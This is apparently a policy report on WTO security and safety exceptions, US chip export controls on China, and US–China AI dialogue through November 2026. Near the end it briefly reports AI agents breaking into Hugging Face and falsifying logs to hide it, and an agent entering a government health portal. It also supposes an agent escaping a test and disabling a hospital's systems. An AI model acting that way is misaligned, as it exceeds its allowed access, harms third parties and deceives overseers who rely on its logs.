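2. It asked whether there was an emergency in international relations. The panel defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified.
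3. It checked that Russia had taken the measures during the emergency, which was a simple matter of dates.
4. It considered whether essential security interests were at stake. These include protecting a country's territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. A government can largely define them for itself, but it must do so in good faith. The further the emergency is from actual war, the more clearly the government has to explain them.
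5. It asked whether the measures could plausibly protect those interests. The panel required only that they not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe in the connection.

Russia passed every step and won. The panel did not weigh the benefits of the restrictions against the harm to Ukrainian exporters, or ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

The United States took part in the case as a third party and agreed with Russia that the panel could not review the decision. It considers the exception *self-judging*. On its reading, the words "which it considers" apply to the whole sentence, including the list of situations, so a panel can only note that a government has invoked the exception. The United States accepts that the other country may seek compensation for lost trade, but not that a panel may rule the measure illegal.

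Both readings fit the grammar well enough, but each has a practical weakness. The American reading lets any member escape any GATT rule by invoking security. Under the panel's reading, three trade specialists in Geneva may have to decide how close two nuclear powers are to war without seeing either country's intelligence. One of the drafters had already warned in 1947 that a tight exception would forbid real security measures, while a loose one would protect commercial measures presented as security measures.

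Later panels took the 2019 approach. In December 2022 they ruled against President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and against an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". They found no emergency grave enough to justify the measures in either case. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments for years. A ruling has no legal force while an appeal is pending, so the United States didn't have to change either measure.

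The wording of another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, shows that negotiators could separate safety from security when they wanted to. The agreement covers compulsory product rules, such as a requirement that every AI server contain a tracking device. Article 2.2 lists "national security requirements" and the protection of "human health or safety" as separate aims. The French and Spanish versions use *sécurité* and *seguridad* for both, but the word for "national" distinguishes the two aims.

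Under this agreement, a government gains less by calling a measure security rather than safety, because Article 2.2 forbids it to restrict trade more than necessary for either aim. The preamble recognises essential security interests, though, so a government could argue that it has more freedom. In 2015, in the committee that oversees the agreement, the United States and others challenged Chinese rules that pushed banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. The Chinese word for "secure" in the rules was *anquan*.

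### A chip ban under both tests

If the United States invoked safety to defend a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, its lawyers might argue that the chips would let a Chinese laboratory train a model that helps people make viruses. Few aims would matter more to a panel than saving lives from an epidemic.

The lawyers would then struggle to show that the ban was necessary. Some dangerous biological models need relatively little computing power, so the ban might contribute little to its aim. China could propose milder measures, such as checks on customers, compulsory testing of models and screening of DNA orders, and the United States would have to explain why these were not good enough.

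The defence would most likely fail because the measure discriminates between countries. Laboratories in America and allied countries can buy the same chips and could build the same dangerous model. The United States would need a safety reason for treating China differently, such as evidence that Chinese laboratories took fewer precautions. Wanting to stay ahead in AI would not qualify, because which country leads does not affect anyone's health.

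If the United States pleaded security instead, it could choose between two of the listed situations. The stronger argument is probably that the chips supply a military establishment "indirectly", since Chinese companies share technology with the armed forces and a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a targeting system. Panels have said very little about how broadly to read "indirectly", which would include even trucks and flour if it covers every product an army might eventually use.

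The argument from an emergency is weaker. In the Hong Kong case, the panel gave weight to the two sides' continued cooperation in many areas. The United States and China trade on a huge scale, and their presidents have discussed the risks of AI in person. Each successful round of safety talks would make it slightly harder to tell a panel that relations had reached a state of emergency, though the talks would not settle the matter, because rivals on the edge of war also talk to each other.

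| Question | Safety defence, Article XX(b) | Security defence, Article XXI(b), as panels read it |
|---|---|---|
| What aim counts? | Protecting life or health | Essential security interests, which the government largely defines |
| Must a special situation exist? | No | Yes: nuclear materials, military supply, war or emergency |
| Who decides whether the measure is necessary? | The panel | The government, if the link is plausible |
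| Do milder alternatives matter? | Yes | No |
| May the government treat countries differently? | Only with a reason that fits the aim | Yes |
| How would a chip ban on China fare? | It would probably fail | It might succeed as a limit on military supply |

On the American reading, the right-hand column is much shorter. The government invokes the exception and the case ends there.

A ban aimed at loss of control would be harder to fit into the security exception than one aimed at an army. A model that escapes its developers could threaten a country's people, so preventing that would qualify as a security interest. But until the model caused a crisis between states, it would not obviously match any of the situations the exception lists. The exception's paragraph on the UN Charter might cover the ban if the Security Council ordered states to control the export of dangerous AI, as it has done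 for materials used in weapons of mass destruction.

### China's complaint about the chip rules

China filed WTO case DS615 on 12 December 2022, two months after the Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and three days after the panels ruled against the steel tariffs. China complained about restrictions on related services and technology as well as goods. The WTO's treaties on services and intellectual property contain security exceptions almost identical to the GATT's, so the argument would be much the same if China objected to limits on renting computing power through the cloud.

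The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was not the place to discuss them. The dispute never got beyond consultations, the first stage. By mid-2025 China had not asked for a panel, so no panel has ruled on whether either exception covers a chip control.

China had good reasons not to hurry. It might have lost on the argument about military supply, and other countries could then have cited the ruling against it. If it had won, the United States could have appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. A similar complaint had also failed in 1949, when Czechoslovakia objected that American export licences discriminated against it. The United States answered that it was withholding goods with possible military uses, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

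The complaint still had some diplomatic value, since China could present itself as the defender of trade rules without risking a judgment.

### Why governments prefer to say "security"

A trade lawyer choosing a label for a new export restriction would nearly always advise the government to call it a security measure. A WTO panel reviewing a safety measure can examine the evidence, look for milder alternatives and ask why some countries are exempt, but it can ask only a few questions about a security measure or, in the American view, none. The security label therefore carries little legal risk at the WTO, though it may make the other country less willing to cooperate on other matters.

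Governments were using national security to justify trade restrictions long before AI. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and boots, arguing that a country needs its own footwear industry in case of war. Other GATT members doubted this, and Sweden dropped most of the limits two years later. The argument had some merit, since soldiers need boots, but it would have covered almost any industry that was losing sales to foreign competitors.

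China's export limits on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, are a more recent example. When the United States, the EU and Japan challenged the limits, China defended them partly as a way to protect people from mining pollution. It lost in 2014 and removed the limits the following year. In April 2025 it again restricted exports, requiring licences for several rare earths, this time on grounds of national security. China was also responding to new American tariffs, so the earlier defeat can't fully explain the wording.

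The incentive also affects governments that sincerely worry about safety. If officials restrict chips mainly because they fear a badly tested model could cause a disaster, they still have a strong legal reason to write "national security" in the regulation. To rely on Article XX(b) instead, they would probably have to set the same safety conditions for a buyer in Texas as for one in Shenzhen.

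## How do governments justify restrictions on AI chips, and where does safety come in?

American officials justify their limits on AI chips on national-security grounds, as a trade lawyer would advise. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has rewritten its rules on chips for China several times since October 2022. It has cited China's army, mass surveillance, dangerous AI models and the American lead in technology. The emphasis has changed from rule to rule, but safety has played little part in the justifications.

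### Military use and surveillance, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for the most advanced AI chips going to China and announced that it would refuse most applications. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies this by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It adds that China was using AI to watch its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

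The rule restricted sales to civilian companies as well as to the army. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same explanation but describes the aim more bluntly, as an attempt to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries.

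BIS mentions China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it doesn't give keeping the United States ahead as a reason for the controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had been more open three weeks earlier, when he said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

The BIS officials were writing shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they treated AI as something that makes an army or a police force more effective. None of their reasons concerns a model that malfunctions or escapes control, and the word "safety" doesn't appear among them.

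The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, slowed down the connections and sold the result to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and looked at computing power alone. It said the new rules would stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage", and it again cited surveillance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power, and BIS faced another decision in 2025.

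### The Diffusion Rule and dangerous models

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious rule on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required companies to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. About 18 close allies got generous exceptions, most other countries got quotas, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights aren't published).

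This was the first chip rule motivated in large part by concern about AI models themselves. When the White House announced it, it warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The first two would have counted as safety risks under the British government's 2023 definition, but the US government called them threats to national security.

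Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law firm's summary of this rule, explains that countries and companies could get the best chips and models if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, a data centre mostly had to guard its buildings and networks and screen its staff and customers. Those are security measures in the engineer's sense, so the word "safety" adds little. But unlike most chip controls, the rule offered buyers more access in return for better precautions.

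The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after complaints from chip companies and allied governments. The administration took eighteen months to publish a replacement.

### Selling the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government changed its position and promised licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

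That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, and that the United States would take 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews each application for the H200 and similar chips individually instead of presuming that it will refuse.

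The main reason BIS gives is the need to keep America's "technological superiority" and its leadership in AI. The conditions follow from that:

- China and Macau may receive no more than half as many units of a chip as American customers have received.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The buyer in China must check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
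- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claims.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200 chips to American customers, for instance, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. This kind of limit preserves a ratio between the two countries' chip supplies. It would be poorly suited to preventing a biological weapon or a runaway model, because a small fraction of those chips could be enough to develop either.

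AI safety researchers also often call for independent testing, but of models rather than chips. The laboratory here measures the chip's speed and memory and does not examine what the buyer trains on it. In its explanation, BIS uses the word "safety" only when describing what such laboratories do in general, which is to check products against "quality, safety, and regulatory standards".

### Can a security restriction have a price?

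Many critics took the payments as evidence that the controls were not really about security. If a chip helps China design missiles, it does so whether or not the US Treasury receives 15% of the price. Liza Tobin, a former China specialist at the National Security Council, asked whether Lockheed Martin would be selling F-35 fighters to China for a commission next. Critics also objected on legal grounds, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for processing a licence.

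The administration replied that these particular chips were not a danger. Trump called the H20 obsolete. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the sales raised no national-security concerns because the United States was withholding its most advanced chips. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, added that it was better to sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology. If they couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, which would then have the money to improve.

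This is a reasonable answer for the H20, because a government can decide that a chip is harmless enough to sell and still ask for a share of the revenue. It works less well for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power on the measure BIS uses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and so helps it develop better frontier models. That is a drawback even if some Chinese developers keep using Nvidia chips.

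The way the government collects its 25% also makes the motives hard to separate. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS's new policy applies only to those shipped to China from the United States, so they have to go there first. This allows the laboratory to test them and customs to collect the 25% as an import tariff, which gets around the ban on taxing exports.

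The objection that the restrictions were *never* about security is still too strong. A deal that Trump made in 2025 can't show what Biden's officials wanted in 2022. In November 2026, Trump's administration also restricted the profitable business of renting chips to Chinese companies, when it could have tried to take a share of the proceeds. The payments do show that security was negotiable for this administration, so foreign governments have reason to be skeptical when Washington says that a control cannot be discussed.

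### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell, and data centres in those countries supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether that included renting.

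In mid-November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop restricted companies from using advanced chips remotely. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

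TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. To calculate it, one takes the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830.

On 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, and the result is the same, which is why BIS multiplies by the length. The threshold is then

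12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips.

The technology news site TechCrunch put the figure at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The number is the same for both models because they have the same computing speed and differ only in memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

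That is a small number of chips. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is fairly typical, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach that total. The remote-access rule therefore affects many customers who could not train a leading model on what they rent. BIS may have wanted to stop companies from combining many medium-sized rentals, and it says it is also concerned about running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a company could have exported more than twice as much computing power without a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

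### How it works for one data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200 chips for a data centre and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory. The laboratory's share comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the company reduced that share to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, the share would be under the threshold. Putting half the chips in a second building wouldn't avoid the licence requirement, because BIS adds up "linked" data centres that share work over a network.

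BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre receiving them has no Chinese customers, because it thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted there. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own licence requirement with different exceptions. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

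The supplier must also find out who owns the data centre and who its customers are. If the data centre refuses to answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation under WilmerHale's reading, so in practice it can't ship until it gets an answer. The controls still apply after delivery. If the company first rents the chips to a Japanese bank and later to the Chinese laboratory, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, according to the National Law Review (2026). Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

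In one exception, a Chinese shop or social network may rent any number of chips for a system that only ranks or recommends products and posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS says such systems "do not pose the same national security threat". Systems that generate text or images don't qualify.

Lawyers doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the power to impose everything in its interim final rule on remote access to GPUs. BIS had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress didn't pass the bill. BIS now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*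 (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable". As recently as May 2026, BIS had told law-abiding data centres that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have been keen on the rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely volunteer that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

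The same rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. BIS still claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. Without that authority, it could do little to control a chip made in Taiwan and used in a Malaysian data centre.

### Where safety comes in

The reasons BIS gave in November 2026 overlap more with safety researchers' concerns than its 2022 reasons did. BIS fears that advanced models could help restricted countries develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) connects the rule with growing concern about AI's use in hacking and in designing biological weapons. That is a fair interpretation, though BIS writes only about what foreign armies and intelligence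 services might do with such models. It does not mention accidents, and the word "safety" does not appear in its summary or statement of purpose.

| Measure | Military use | Human rights | Dangerous AI capabilities | Technological lead | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Main reason | Yes | Only as an aid to armies and police | Not given as a reason | No |
| October 2023 rule | Main reason | Yes | Only as an aid to armies and police | Military advantage | No |
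| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A condition for buyers |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | A limit on who may buy | No | No | Main reason | Only in describing test laboratories |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Main reason | No | Yes | In the press release | No |

For applications involving the five added countries, the National Law Review lists three things that BIS will consider: the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. None of these concerns how carefully the customer tests its models, so following the recommendations in Beijing's safety framework would not help a Chinese laboratory obtain chips.

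Chip controls do have some safety benefit. A reckless laboratory that can't get enough chips can't train the largest models, whatever the government's stated reason for the controls. But this benefit is accidental, and it applies only to laboratories in countries the controls target.

### China's version of the same argument

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain 漏洞后门安全风险, the *anquan* (安全) risks from flaws and "backdoors" that might let someone track the chip or shut it down remotely. *Anquan* clearly means "security" here. The regulator referred to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. The lawmakers had proposed this as a security measure to catch smugglers, but the regulator treated it as a security risk, although Congress had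 not yet passed it.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Ten days later, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster complained that the H20 was neither advanced, nor environmentally friendly, nor 安全, a word that can mean "safe" or "secure". English-language reports translated it as "safe", which could have led readers to think the complaint was about physical hazards rather than security.

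Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have been worried about backdoors, as any government in their place would be. They also had a good commercial reason, since every H20 that a Chinese company didn't buy was a possible order for Huawei. The American objection to the revenue share also concerned a commercial motive, though one for allowing sales rather than discouraging them. In both cases, it is equally hard to prove that the commercial motive drove the decision.

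China's export controls resemble the American ones even more closely. When Washington tightened its chip rules in December 2024, China responded by restricting exports of "dual use" minerals to American military users, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) records. China's commerce ministry cited national security and its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. It gave the same reasons for requiring rare-earth export licences in April 2025.

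In October 2025 the ministry extended its controls much further, to some goods made entirely outside China. A foreign manufacturer could need the ministry's permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. The ministry would decide case by case on rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. American officials called this an outrageous reach into other countries' trade, but the ministry had copied the approach from the United States, which has controlled foreign products containing American technology for years.

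Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments had called their measures essential to national security, but suspended them in return for trade concessions. Those claims may have been sincere, since a threat to cut off supplies can serve a real security interest and still be worth trading away. But it is difficult to tell from a government's security language which measures it will bargain over.

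### Do allied agreements combine the two?

The United States has also tried to bring allies into its chip policy. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration with it in December 2025, and others, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, joined in early 2026. The non-binding declaration covers AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and the partners say they want to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It uses the term "economic security" and does not cover AI safety, and the AI institutes have no part in it.

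The institutes do appear in the Technology Prosperity Deals that the United States signed in autumn 2025 with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These are also non-binding and cover subjects from quantum computing to nuclear power. In the British deal's chapter on AI, the two governments promise that the American center and the AI Security Institute will work more closely on measuring what advanced models can do, and will exchange staff. The chapter also promotes sales of American and British technology.

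The Japanese and Korean deals appear to come closer to combining safety work with export controls. They provide for cooperation between the AI institutes and call for stricter enforcement of measures, including export controls, that protect sensitive technology. But neither commitment depends on the other. For example, Japan doesn't have to tighten its controls for its institute to see American test results.

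Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines safety and export controls more deliberately. Its chapter on international policy calls for testing advanced models for national-security risks and persuading allies to copy American export controls, and it suggests tariffs on those that undercut them. The plan is an American strategy that no ally signed.

When safety work is part of a trade package, unrelated trade disputes can disrupt it. In December 2025 the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain because of disputes over Britain's tax on digital companies and its food standards. The British and American institutes had been testing models together since before the deal and evidently didn't need it, as they still published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

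## What happens when the United States and China discuss safety while chip controls stand?

The United States and China have no routine of joint testing like the one that kept the British and American institutes working together during a trade dispute. The two countries began official talks on AI in May 2024. American chip controls have been in force throughout the talks, and China wants the controls loosened. The two governments have still reached a few brief understandings, none legally binding.

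### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the two delegations differed greatly. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Four other Chinese bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, attended in support.

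The two governments published separate accounts of the talks instead of a joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans expressed concern about the misuse of AI, including by China, and described an open channel on risk and safety as part of managing competition responsibly. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance, a position the Americans did not endorse.

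Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to the meeting to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, also blame this mismatch. But they describe the subject of the meeting as military AI, so even sympathetic American accounts differ on what the two sides were supposed to discuss.

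Geopolitechs suggests that China saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier used climate talks. Raising chips fit that aim, and it would be natural to begin with them because they were China's biggest grievance.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, has given another explanation, that Beijing suspected a trap. The suspicion is understandable, because Sullivan had publicly called for the largest possible lead in chips, and a limit on the most capable models would be a greater burden on a country still trying to build them. This is only the American account, but it fits China's choice of delegation, since a diplomat can object to export controls without revealing anything about Chinese models.

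### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the APEC summit in Lima, six months after Geneva. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

The sentence covers only the decision to fire, so either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or to advise the person who decides. If the software wrongly reports an attack, a human still makes the decision, but with bad information.

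MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping nuclear weapons under human control, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. This made the understanding easy to reach. It was also hard for a trade dispute to damage, because a government that gave software control of its nuclear weapons in protest at a chip ban would endanger itself. The United States tightened its chip rules just over two weeks after the announcement and China restricted mineral exports in reply, but neither is known to have withdrawn the statement.

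### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump returned to office, his government showed little interest in reviving the AI dialogue and dealt with China mainly over chips and computing power. MacCarthy and Schonander say this changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. The company did not release the model publicly, but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None were Chinese, and Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

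Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, Chinese commentators watched to see whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would go with him, because they took Huang's presence as a hint about chip exports. Huang was not on the White House's first list of business leaders but boarded the presidential plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to Fudan University in Shanghai.

Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, and that he wanted some even though they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Both governments could oppose that danger without discussing their own militaries.

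On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to open a dialogue between governments. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, talked about development, governance and the progress of civilisation, and did not mention terrorists or criminals. The White House had then made no formal announcement. Its fact sheet on the visit covered aircraft, beef and rare earths, and Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists no item on AI.

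Within a month the United States had begun to restrict models as well as chips. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export control order limiting foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but only approved American users could use Mythos, the stronger model. A Chinese official who wanted to discuss Mythos-style cyberattacks with Americans would therefore have to do so without access to the model.

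### Washington, September 2026

Bessent, who also handles trade with China, was responsible for the preparations. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that he would lead the American delegation. He worked out the arrangement with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart in the trade talks. Trade negotiators were now in charge of the safety talks on both sides, although the Americans had complained in Geneva that trade crept into a conversation about safety.

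Each side had a self-flattering explanation for the other's interest in talks. Bessent had told CNBC in May that the discussions would be different if China were as far ahead as the United States was. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes Bessent as warning two weeks before the summit that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

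Both sides also had real concerns about safety. Singer told ThePrint that Chinese officials worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. Americans usually make this complaint about China, but the Chinese worry was fair, since American AI agents had broken into other people's computers over the summer.

Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September and said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China felt the same. But Xi wanted him to loosen the chip restrictions, as The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports. American officials had already refused to trade away export controls for concessions, though they would discuss existing chip licences, according to The Tribune's *Trump receives Xi Jinping at White House*.

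After the summit, the two governments used different names for their AI dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House also says that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September welcomes Washington's use of the term but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed an "artificial intelligence dialogue" among eight results of the visit, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, from a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times.

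The disagreement over the name does little harm, since both governments mean the same technology. Neither name contains "safety" or "security", so neither side had to say in the name whether it was preventing accidents or guarding against an opponent. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was more worried that the talks might expand in scope, and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

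### What would count as an incident?

The two governments also agreed in September to open a channel to warn each other about "SI incidents". The fact sheet does not define an incident. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national-security threats. Under that proposal, even a pure accident would have to threaten national security to require an alert.

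Such a threshold can make sense. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and could easily take it for an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns of this mistake. American officials could use the channel to explain promptly that nobody had ordered the intrusion and to tell the hospital what to block. The channel would therefore be most useful for conveying the distinction engineers draw between harm caused by an attacker and harm without one.

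China would still need a reason to believe the message, because a government caught spying on a hospital network might also call it an accident. The American company could support its account with logs showing how the agent got out and what it did, but Chinese hackers might use the same logs to repeat the attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how it protected sensitive information.

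Recent incidents suggest what might set off an alert. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Triolo thinks this kind of unauthorised access is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus alerts on serious physical or economic damage. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both accidents and deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

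All of this depends on the governments learning about incidents. Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold and probably some technical staff. The American practices for AI incidents published that autumn ask companies to notify the government but do not require it. In the hospital example, Chinese officials might therefore learn of the accident from the hospital before anyone in Washington knew.

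As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side would do after receiving an alert.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but had "no illusions" about their differences. Most of the specialists VOA had interviewed earlier would have counted even a first exchange of information about incidents and risks as a success.

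Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue session due that month took place. No report of a formal session has come to light, nor has any list of participants, agreed testing method or announcement that the incident channel is open. Officials may have met privately without publishing anything about it.

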